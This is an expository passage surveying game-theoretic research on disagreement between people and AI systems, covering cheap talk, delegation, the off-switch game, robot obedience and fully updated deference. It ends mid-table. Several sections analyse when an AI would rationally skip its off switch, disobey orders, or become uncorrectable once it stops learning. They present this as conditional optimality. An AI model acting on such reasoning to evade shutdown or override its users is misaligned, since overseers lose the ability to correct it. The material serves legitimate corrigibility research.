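Agents can agree and still leave useful knowledge unused. In the two-coin game from Garber and colleagues, the project pays off only if the coins differ. Players who only exchange probabilities both put the chance of success at 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing. They earn ½ on average if they carry out the project on this basis, but would earn 1 if they told each other what they saw. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use the same structure in *Collaborative Prediction* to show that agreement does not guarantee that agents have pooled their information.

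They also give a condition under which agents can make good use of their combined knowledge by exchanging only predictions. The condition is that whenever a rule using both agents' data can predict better than a constant guess, at least one agent can do slightly better than a constant guess with its own data. The two coins don't meet this condition because each coin is useless by itself. A medical scan and a physical examination are more likely to meet it, since each usually reveals something about the illness on its own.

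Agreeing on actions can also be difficult. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. Their guaranteed payoff shrinks exponentially as the problem requires more communication. Even when a short conversation could solve the problem, this exchange can take arbitrarily long. Two agents with a common payoff may therefore do better to share the facts behind their opinions, if the weaker agent can understand those facts.

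### Whether rational agents can have different priors

Some theorists think that agents like the patient and adviser, with priors of 1% and 50%, can't both be rational. Aumann credits the economist John Harsanyi with the classic argument that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann saw that the agreement theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he didn't consider this conclusive, since they may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

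Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have different utilities but not different prior probabilities. Economists widely use Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, which derives both separately for each decision-maker. On this view, a patient who starts at 1% is no more irrational than one who dislikes hospitals.

Cowen and Hanson's reply, as Aaronson credits it, is to ask where the priors came from. If a teacher or a friend caused the difference, then the two people had the same prior before that influence, and their apparent difference in priors is a difference in experience. Going back far enough leaves only differences in genes. A person then has to explain why he trusts an opinion he would not hold if he had been born with different genes.

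Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, formalizes this argument by giving agents beliefs about how they got their priors. To be consistent, an agent with an unusual prior must believe that his own prior would have been different only if the actual chances had been different, while other people's priors vary for reasons unrelated to those chances. The patient would have to think that his 1% depends on the actual chances and that the adviser's 50% is an accident. If they agree that both numbers are accidents, they can't rationally keep them. If they settle on the average, 25.5%, they both update to 87% after the test result and choose the operation.

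Cowen and Hanson leave open which priors are rational and ask whether people live up to their own standards. They tentatively conclude that people usually don't. In their view, people typically disagree because each person assumes, as a prior, that he reasons better than others, an assumption people disapprove of in anyone else. They cite a survey in which 94% of professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. They also observe that people disagree especially often about who is more able. A patient and an adviser may therefore disagree about the capability gap itself.

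Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, traces disagreement between agents with limited reasoning to their beliefs about error. Suppose two agents want to reason perfectly from a common prior but lack the computing power. If they meet some easily checked standards of consistency, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about the average size of an error. That average is the same in every possible state of the world, so the disagreement isn't fundamentally due to differences in what the agents have seen. If the adviser's advantage is in reasoning, showing the patient more scans may not help, because he doubts her reliability.

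Even a convincing argument for common priors would not guarantee agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the theorem's proof also assumes it is common knowledge which prior the agents share and that each updates it by the standard rule. An argument that rational agents have the same prior doesn't establish that they know they do. And a person and an AI system that start from different priors can come into conflict even if ideal agents would not. Hanson's argument gives them a reason to revise their priors, but only if both accept it.

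### When one agent lacks the other's concepts

All these results assume that the two agents describe the world in the same terms. The definition of a shared goal assumes this too, because two agents can rank all outcomes the same way only if both can tell the outcomes apart.

Suppose the patient thinks of recovery as being able to walk and eat again. The adviser knows two treatments that are certain to achieve this, but one also changes his memory in a subtle way that he has no concept for. Both treatments satisfy his goal equally well as he understands it, so she can't learn which he would prefer by studying the goal more closely. She could teach him enough about memory to form a preference, but that takes time.

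*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) treats this as a communication problem. In its model, a person and an AI system with much greater capacity have different sets of concepts, and this mismatch makes communication harder by at least some minimum amount, whatever method they use. The theory describes how that minimum depends on the gap in capacity, but it can't be used to calculate the minimum for a particular person and AI system. It does suggest explaining things in stages, through concepts of intermediate difficulty.

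The weaker agent may be unable to grasp some concepts, however much effort goes into explaining them. In the chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, while a fungus is killing the colonies. If the humans only carry out tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, they do nothing about the disease. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection. If they may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies still collapse.

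Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In one scenario, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. In another, they may do anything except change what the ants care about most. They use whole planets to protect the ants, but the ants never leave Earth, because moving them would violate the sacred concept of the Ant Hill.

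The most ambitious humans set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. This resembles the long-distance wishes in Yudkowsky's proposal. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would be very different from real ants.

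The council members disagree, although they all want what the ants want. The ants prefer food to hunger and safety to anteaters, but they have no preferences about spaceships. Two humans could respect every preference the ants have and still make opposite decisions about space travel. As the capability gap grows, the stronger agent can therefore face more choices that the original goal doesn't settle, even if it never abandons that goal.

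The stronger agent may also discover that part of the goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Conitzer gives the example of people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI system that knows there are no ghosts could conclude that it has nothing to do, or it could look after something else that matters to those people, such as their family graves. The goal doesn't determine which the system should do, because it was written on the assumption that ghosts exist.

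Conitzer allows that AI might end up only somewhat ahead of people, rather than as far beyond them as people are beyond ants. In that case, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident of this, because it requires that nothing important be beyond human understanding. He notes that physicists have had quantum mechanics for a century and have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

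## Disagreement over means and who gets to decide

Two people can talk until talking no longer helps, still disagree about what will work, and have to act anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses two people who both intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. It uses the case to explain a condition that Michael Bratman proposed in 1992. On his account, the painters don't share an intention to paint the house unless each also intends that their more detailed plans will fit together.

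### Plans that do not fit together

If the painters like different colours, they do not have a shared goal, but painters who do share a goal can clash in the same way just because their beliefs differ. Suppose both want only to sell the house for as much as possible. Each expects it to fetch $300,000 in their own colour, $280,000 in the other's colour and $240,000 if it is half green and half purple. Each would rather give way than sell a two-coloured house, but would most prefer that the other give way.

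If they buy paint separately, each should insist on their own colour if they think the other is more than 40% likely to give way. When both are 40% likely to give way, neither can gain by changing their behaviour, and they buy different colours 52% of the time. Each expects $264,000 on average, less than they would expect if the whole house were painted in the colour they think is wrong.

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) describes two people who intend to travel to Boston together. Each intends the trip to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out one throwing the other into the trunk of a car and driving there. A stronger partner could therefore achieve a shared goal without acting together with the weaker one. The two may also have quite different reasons for going, so people can act together without having the same goal. Bratman regards a shared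 intention as a framework for bargaining over details, but it doesn't settle whose plan gives way. An obvious solution is for one person to listen to the other and then decide.

### Why honest advice breaks down

Listening works less well than it seems if the listener and the adviser openly disagree about what the facts imply. Suppose a blood test gives a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser can read it. The patient believes the right dose of a drug equals the number. The adviser thinks the published dosing table is out of date and the right dose is the number plus *b*. Both want the right dose and measure the loss from a wrong one as the square of the error. If the number is *m* and the patient takes a dose *y*, the patient thinks the loss is (*y* − *m*)² and the adviser thinks it is (*y* − *m* − *b*)².

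These are the payoffs in a standard example of cheap talk, meaning messages that the listener cannot check and that do not themselves lower the sender's payoff. Course slides from Duke University (2025) illustrate them with a manager who knows how much investment a firm needs but wants to invest more because he likes building an empire. A manager who wanted exactly what the shareholders want, but believed investment is more profitable than they think, would send the same messages.

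Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the patient takes whatever number the adviser reports. She reports the true number plus 0.1, since that gives him what she thinks is the right dose. He knows this, so he subtracts 0.1 from her report. She responds by adding 0.2, and because each adjustment prompts another, exact reporting is not stable.

Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose she says only "low" or "high", and he takes a dose of 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the number is 0.25, she thinks the right dose is 0.35. "Low" would put him 0.20 below that and "high" would put him 0.30 above it, so she says "low". If the number is 0.35, she thinks the right dose is 0.45, and she says "high" because it brings him closer. She switches at exactly 0.3, where both messages lead to equally large errors. The average number is 0.15 below that point and 0.65 above it, so his doses are also the right responses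 to her messages. She no longer gains by exaggerating, because saying "high" when the number is below 0.3 would lead him to take far too much.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of a broad class of such games, the informed person in effect reports only which interval the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

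In the dosing example, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is ½ − 2*b*. It falls as the disagreement grows and reaches 0 at *b* = 0.25, after which talk carries no information. Three messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Even when two messages are possible, the patient may ignore everything the adviser says, and then the adviser has no reason to say anything useful.

The patient can improve matters by taking her view seriously. If he thinks his formula and hers are equally likely to be right, the dose he considers best becomes the number plus 0.05. This halves the gap between them and makes three messages possible. By contrast, a manager who wants to run a larger company would not want it any less just because shareholders became less sure of their own judgment. New evidence about the dosing table could also close the gap, so a conflict over means is easier to resolve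 than a conflict of interest. Until someone finds that evidence, both kinds of conflict have the same effect on what people can tell each other.

### Handing over the decision

The patient can also let the adviser choose the dose. She will always give 0.1 more than he thinks right, so by his standard he loses 0.1² = 0.010. If he hears her advice and then decides himself, he loses 0.031 on average. If he decides without any information, his best choice is 0.5, and he loses 0.083 on average. He should therefore delegate even if he is certain that her formula is wrong. She ranks the three options the same way, because by her standard the losses are 0, 0.041 and 0.093.

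Delegating beats listening in this example whenever talk can carry any information. With two messages, the patient's average loss from listening is 1/48 + *b*², which always exceeds the loss of *b*² from delegating. But when *b* rises above about 0.29, *b*² exceeds 0.083, the average loss from taking a dose of 0.5 regardless of the test. He then does best to keep control and take that dose, which leaves her knowledge of the result unused. At *b* = 0.3, his choice produces an average loss of 0.083 by his own standard and 0.173 by hers.

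Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decision-maker prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with that agent, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty.

This means that a wider gap in information strengthens the case for delegating. The cost of delegating depends only on the disagreement, while the cost of keeping control grows with the range of facts that only the adviser knows. The table gives the patient's losses by his own lights when *b* stays at 0.1 but the range of possible test results changes:

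| Width of the range of results | Adviser decides | Patient listens and decides | Patient decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.333 |

He keeps control when the range is narrowest, because he already knows roughly what dose he needs. When the range is widest, he loses at least six times as much by keeping control as by delegating.

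The argument depends on the disagreement staying the same as the gap widens. If an adviser who learns twice as much also comes to disagree twice as strongly about what her knowledge implies, the case for delegating is no stronger, because it depends on the ratio of *b* to the width of the range. The patient also has to know roughly how large the disagreement is. If there's a 90% chance that the adviser agrees with him completely and a 10% chance that *b* is 1, his average loss from delegating is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. That is worse than deciding uninformed, even though she would probably do exactly what he wants.

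### Vetoes, intermediaries and coarser tests

Dessein shows that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the patient lets the adviser propose a dose but can refuse it and take the standard 0.5. If the test result is 0.55, she wants to give 0.65. He would refuse, since the standard dose is closer to what he thinks is right. He will accept a dose above the standard only if it is high enough that he infers a high test result.

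In one equilibrium of this game, the adviser never proposes a dose between 0.5 and 0.9. The patient gets 0.5 for every number from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.9 for every number from 0.6 to 0.8. Judged by his own preferences, his average loss is 0.015, which is 50% more than without a veto. Judged by hers, the adviser's loss rises from zero to about 0.005. The veto makes both of them worse off even though the patient never uses it against a serious proposal, because the adviser adjusts her proposals to what he will accept.

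Dessein also finds cases in which it is best to hand control to an intermediary, who can use some of the adviser's knowledge that would otherwise be wasted. Suppose *b* is 0.3, so that the patient would rather decide uninformed than let the adviser decide. A nurse thinks the right dose is the number plus 0.15, halfway between the patient's view and the adviser's. If the nurse chooses the dose after listening to the adviser, the adviser can credibly send either of two messages, and the patient loses 0.066 instead of 0.083. When *b* is between about 0.20 and 0.35, an intermediary halfway between the two is better for the patient than either keeping control or delegating to the adviser.

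The patient may do better still by limiting what the adviser learns. Suppose *b* is 0.1 again, but the test now reveals only which fifth of the range the number falls in. If it falls in the middle fifth, its average value is 0.5, and the adviser thinks the best dose is 0.6. An honest report leads to a dose of 0.5. Claiming the next fifth up would lead to 0.7, which is just as far from 0.6, so she has no reason to lie and the patient can believe her. His loss falls to 0.003, a third of the loss from delegating and about a tenth of the loss from listening to an adviser who has the full result.

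*Informational control and organizational design* proves a general version of this reversal. Dessein's ranking of delegation above communication no longer holds when preferences are close if the decision-maker can limit how precise the expert's information is without learning its content.

The coarser test also helps the adviser, by her own estimate. Her loss is 0.041 when she has the full result and the patient decides, and it falls to 0.013 with the coarser test. So learning more can lead her to make both of them worse off, even though they want the same thing. The theorem that information cannot hurt a team doesn't apply because they have no common prior. Her extra knowledge would do no harm if he let her decide.

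### Authority among people who openly disagree

Firms usually settle disagreements over means by letting a manager give orders. Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, asks why employees obey a manager they openly disagree with. In this theory, the manager gains authority from two ordinary features of firms, their ownership of the assets and pay that depends only weakly on results.

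Suppose a project is worth $100,000 if it succeeds. An employee thinks her own method has an 80% chance of success and the method her manager has ordered has a 50% chance. If she gets 10% of the project's value, she expects to gain $3,000 by disobeying, but with a 1% share she expects to gain only $300. If the risk of dismissal costs her $1,000, she disobeys only when she has the larger share. She would also have less to fear from dismissal if she owned the equipment and could take the project elsewhere.

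This makes it harder to secure cooperation by giving everyone the same goal. The profit-sharing that Groves considered makes managers act as a team if they agree on the facts. If they disagree, a larger share of the profit gives each manager a stronger motive to ignore orders that seem mistaken. An agent that cares about the common payoff as much as its partner does, and is confident in its own method, has the most to gain from disobeying, so it is harder to direct than an employee who cares little about how the project turns out.

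Obeying an order also doesn't make it correct. If the employee is right about the two methods, deferring to the manager lowers the firm's chance of success by 30 percentage points, but if the manager is right, it prevents a mistake. In both cases, deferring keeps them from each carrying out half of a different plan, as the two house painters might.

### How disagreement can encourage a search for evidence

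Open disagreement can be useful because both sides may want more evidence, each expecting it to prove them right. In the earlier example, the patient puts his chance of having the rare form at 17% and wants the drug, while the adviser puts it at 95% and wants to operate. If she can run another test that is right 80% of the time, she will see a 77% chance that it indicates the rare form, while he will see a 70% chance that it indicates the common one.

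A result indicating the rare form would raise his estimate to 45%, just above the 43% at which the operation becomes the better choice. The adviser expects the test to raise his chance of recovery from 23% to 54%, because she thinks it will probably change his mind. If she agreed with him that the chance of the rare form was 17%, she would expect the test to improve his chance of recovery by only 0.4 percentage points, and would hardly bother with it if it took her much work.

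*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision-maker who have the same preferences but different priors. The adviser can work to find evidence, then show or withhold it. Disagreement makes the adviser work harder, since evidence is the only way to change the decision, but it also gives the adviser a motive to hide results that support the other view. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees to some extent.

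The adviser's effort in this model burdens only the adviser, which is a small departure from a fully shared goal. If the test also burdened the patient, the two would disagree about whether to run it, since he thinks it is worth 0.4 points and she thinks it is worth 30.

Who decides can also affect what the adviser chooses to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) analyze an expert and a decision-maker whose ideal actions are partly aligned. An expert with full control learns which action is best by the expert's own standards and takes it, but one who can only give advice knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such information. Deimen and Szalay identify problems in which the expert responds by gathering information that is equally useful to both, so communication works better than delegation. The losses in the dosing example favour delegation partly because the adviser there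 has no choice about what to learn.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Two agents who disagree about the facts may still agree on a plan for settling the matter later. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the form such a plan must take if no change can improve it for one agent without making it worse for the other. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

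If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour itself, but both are glad to bet on it. Critch and Russell prove that a robot can't achieve 27 for both by giving their interests fixed weights, and that the weights have to change once the robot sees the cake.

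In their general rule, each agent starts with a weight. After every observation, the plan multiplies each weight by the probability that the agent had assigned to what happened. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights and *o* is everything observed so far, the plan chooses the action that maximizes

*w*₁ P₁(*o*) E₁[*u*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ P₂(*o*) E₂[*u*₂ | *o*],

where P and E are each agent's own probabilities and expectations, and *u* is the agent's payoff. If the agents always make the same forecasts, the relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to an older one from Harsanyi that simply adds up payoffs with fixed weights.

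With a shared goal, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the same, and the expression means that the pair should act like a single agent whose prior is a weighted mixture of their two priors and who updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose they start with equal weights, and the first agent gives an event a 90% chance while the second gives it 30%. If the event happens, their weights become 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If it doesn't, the first agent's weight falls to 0.125 and the second's rises to 0.875.

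Such a plan can appeal to both agents even though they have nothing to divide. Suppose each thinks its own method has an 80% chance of succeeding and the other's has a 40% chance. If they choose a method by coin toss, each expects a 60% chance of success. If they instead use the first agent's method when the event happens and the second's when it doesn't, the first expects a 76% chance and the second expects 68%. Both prefer this plan to the coin toss because each thinks the event will probably turn out in the way that selects its own method.

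A capability gap can then transfer control quickly. Suppose a stronger agent assigns an 80% chance to each outcome that occurs, while a weaker agent assigns it 60%. If they begin with equal weights, the stronger agent has 95% of the weight after ten independent observations. The weaker agent agreed to this at the start, but it expected to predict better than it did.

The party that loses influence may therefore want to back out. Suppose the patient and adviser had averaged their original priors before the shared test, purely as a compromise. The test result would have moved 90% of the weight to the adviser, and the joint plan would have been to operate, treating the rare form as 87% likely. But the patient would still have preferred the drug. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such agreements depend on people remaining willing to honour them after their implicit bets are settled.

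The timing of the compromise also matters. If the two had waited until after the test to average their opinions, they would have reached 56% instead of 87%. They would choose the operation either way, but if an action made sense only above 60%, they would take it only if they had averaged their opinions before the test.

The rule also requires each agent to know the other's prior and to have finished learning from it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls the disagreement that remains a "persistent disagreement" and suggests the rule for cases such as a couple sharing a household robot or two nations sharing a powerful AI system. The theory covers the choice of a policy in advance. If the owners keep some control over the system after building it, a disappointed owner could try to take back the decision. Critch and Russell leave that case for later work.

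Mixing beliefs becomes harder when the agents aren't sure of their own probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who each regard a range of probabilities as plausible. In one example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both value a reform at 30 if conditions turn out well and −70 if they don't, and the status quo at 0. The reform is worth trying only if good conditions are at least 70% likely. Ann thinks their probability is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so Ann is unsure about the reform and Bob is against it.

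A group that adopted Ann's most optimistic figure of 80% would go ahead, although neither Ann nor Bob thinks the evidence supports doing so. Kurata and Nakamura avoid this by requiring the group to consider, for every pair of figures that Ann and Bob find plausible, some average of the two. One such pair is Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%. Any average of these is below 70%, so the group can't conclude that the reform is at least as good as doing nothing. The same safeguard would prevent two agents from adopting the stronger one's most optimistic estimate when that agent has doubts of its own.

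### When any one agent can act alone

All these arrangements depend on the agents being able to settle who decides. But sometimes any one of them can act alone, and nobody can undo the act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish how they did it. Any one of them can publish. They all want what is best for the world, but they may judge the benefits and dangers differently.

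Suppose publication is worth −1, and each scientist's estimate of that value is off by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A scientist who publishes whenever the estimate is above 0 will publish by mistake 16% of the time. If five scientists make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. Adding well-meaning people makes the mistake more likely because the most optimistic person decides. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

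Giving each of the five scientists a veto would create the opposite problem, because at least one would wrongly block a publication truly worth +1 in 58% of cases.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own estimates would suggest. They can pool their information, consider that the others have chosen not to act, or follow a group decision. A simple way to account for the others is to require a higher estimate before acting. If the scientists publish only when their estimate is above 1, the chance that someone wrongly publishes falls from 58% to 11%. If publication were truly worth +1, someone would still publish 97% of the time.

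Now suppose that one scientist is four times as accurate as the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The chance that the group publishes by mistake depends heavily on how it decides:

| How the group decides | All five equally accurate | One far more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| One agent decides, the most accurate if there is one | 16% | 0.003% |

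If any of five scientists may act alone, one scientist's greater accuracy does little good, because the other four can still make the mistake. If those four defer to the most accurate scientist, the risk almost disappears. But when all five are equally accurate, leaving the decision to one of them is much worse than a vote. A large capability gap can therefore make deferring better than voting, though the others may object to losing their say for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

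The gain from deferring depends on the expert's errors being random. Suppose the expert's estimates vary just as little but are on average 1.5 too high, perhaps because the expert started from a mistaken prior. The expert would wrongly publish 98% of the time. The consistency of the estimates would not reveal the problem, and might even make the others more willing to defer.

The group also has to agree on which member is the expert. If each of the four less accurate scientists believes that he or she is the accurate one, none of them will defer, and the chance of a mistake goes back up to 50%.

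## When a better-informed assistant should act without asking

An assistant can tell a person its plan and wait for an answer instead of acting immediately. If the two share a goal, waiting is worthwhile only when the person's answer is likely to improve the decision. That depends on what the person knows that the assistant doesn't, and on how reliably the person uses that knowledge.

### The off-switch game

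*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a person and a robot. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both receive *U* if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. The person knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

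The game addresses an old worry that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective afterwards. This reason disappears if the person never errs. The person then stops the action exactly when *U* is negative, so waiting for their answer is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This follows from the theorem that information cannot hurt, since the person's answer gives the robot information about *U*.

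Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, while waiting for a faultless person to decide is worth *p*. If the robot is 80% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.8.

Waiting helps only if the person's answer depends on *U*. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would lead to either acting or switching off by chance, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

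### How reliable the person has to be

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

*p*(1 − *e*) − (1 − *p*)*e* = *p* − *e*.

This is at least as much as acting is worth if *e* is no more than 1 − *p*. Since 1 − *p* is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted, the rule says that the robot should wait if the person errs less often than it would. (When *p* is below ½, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, and it should wait if *e* is no more than *p*.)

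The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident while the person continues to err 10% of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |

The person is equally reliable in the first and last rows, but by the last row the robot has learned enough to do better alone. The robot needs to be more confident to act alone when a mistake would do more harm. If a bad action does 10 units of harm instead of 1, a robot that is 95% confident should wait for anyone who errs less than 34% of the time.

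Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell a real fault from an imaginary one, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. If β is 1, the person allows an action worth 1 in 73% of cases and an action worth 5 in 99%. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

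σ²*S* − |μ|*C*.

*S* is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with *U*, and *C* is the chance that the person reverses what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if those reversals were random. The first term is what it gains because they aren't, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Designers could make a robot defer more by giving it more doubt than the evidence supports, but it would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and creating a given incentive to wait reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too certain won't wait for an irrational person and one that is too uncertain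 isn't much use.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person communicates a preference, and a robot uses it to estimate what the person values. When the person's rationality is limited, the robot will keep deferring to the person only if it is uncertain about its estimate. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

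### Obedience and performance

The same trade-off appears when a person gives one order after another. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an assistant that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The assistant learns about these preferences from the person's orders, which are sometimes wrong.

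An assistant that always obeys can do no better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues prove that the best assistant estimates the person's preferences from every order so far and takes the action with the highest expected value. On average, this assistant never does worse than a blindly obedient one. It always obeys if and only if the person never errs. Otherwise, it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows an order only when the order is right. Its advantage over blind obedience is eventually largest with an erratic person, but takes longer to develop because that person's orders are weaker evidence of their preferences.

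These results assume the assistant knows which features could matter. Suppose it must book one of three hotels, each more central than the last and more expensive in proportion. A traveller who cared only about price and location, each with a fixed weight, would never strictly prefer the middle one. If the assistant knows of no other features, it will treat an order for the middle hotel as a mistake and book another. But the traveller may use a wheelchair, and the middle hotel may be the only one without stairs.

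In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, an assistant that was missing some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this loss "rebellion regret". An assistant that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. It is therefore safer for an assistant's model of what people want to include too many features than too few.

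Milli and colleagues also describe how an assistant can detect that its model is too simple. An assistant that looks for the preferences that make the orders most likely should follow almost any first order, because a single order usually fits some set of preferences. It can therefore obey the first ten orders and check how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have rejected many of them, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

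### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

If an assistant defers only because it is uncertain, it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raised it as an objection to using assistance games to keep AI systems correctable.

The problem can arise long before the assistant has finished learning, because the assistant can predict that it will become better informed. Suppose it is 50% sure that an action is good and the person errs 10% of the time, so that waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.40. If the assistant could observe the person for longer and then judge the action correctly 99% of the time, deciding alone would be worth 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. It would then prefer to remain switched on and decide later, even though it has no idea yet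 whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their result, which assumes that the person's use of the switch is the only source of information about *U*.

If the assistant would be right 99% of the time, the person also gains when it refuses to defer. But it may become confident and be wrong. If it were right only half the time, deciding alone would be worth nothing, and both would lose the 0.40 they could have had.

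*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a written exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, and gives an example of how this might happen. An AI system considers only three things people might want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips and people object, it learns that they don't want blue ones. But if it then concludes that they want red paperclips, no later objection can teach it that they want neither paperclips nor staples, because it never gave that possibility any probability.

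Russell replies that the system could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given it an absurd prior. A sensible system would start with a prior that rules out very little and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission. He adds that a slightly wrong prior may do little harm. If it leads the system to a goal that gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably far better off than they would be without help. He also rejects the complaint that learning people's values only moves the problem back a step, from getting the values right to getting the learning rule right. Nobody can write down the square root of a trillion-digit number from memory, he says, but writing a correct method for calculating it is real progress.

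Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values would be much simpler than the values themselves, but he thinks any rule people currently know how to state would end up far from what they want. The system would stop investigating when it expected no further evidence to be worth gathering, then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, even if it was still uncertain. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce a system that does the right thing but can't be corrected, so if the designers had left out a line of code, the system would not let them add it.

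The article's central question is whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of what people want that no evidence would correct. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show that this can happen on a small scale, because no number of orders can teach an assistant how much a feature matters if its model leaves that feature out. Their check shows that orders can still reveal that something is missing. But designers have to build in the rule that the assistant obeys when its model fails the check, because an assistant that fully trusts its model would have no reason to obey.

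### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an assistant may have good reason to act without asking even if the person never errs and the assistant knows exactly what the person wants.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the available code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, drop it, or leave the decision to the person. Dropping it is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

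| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
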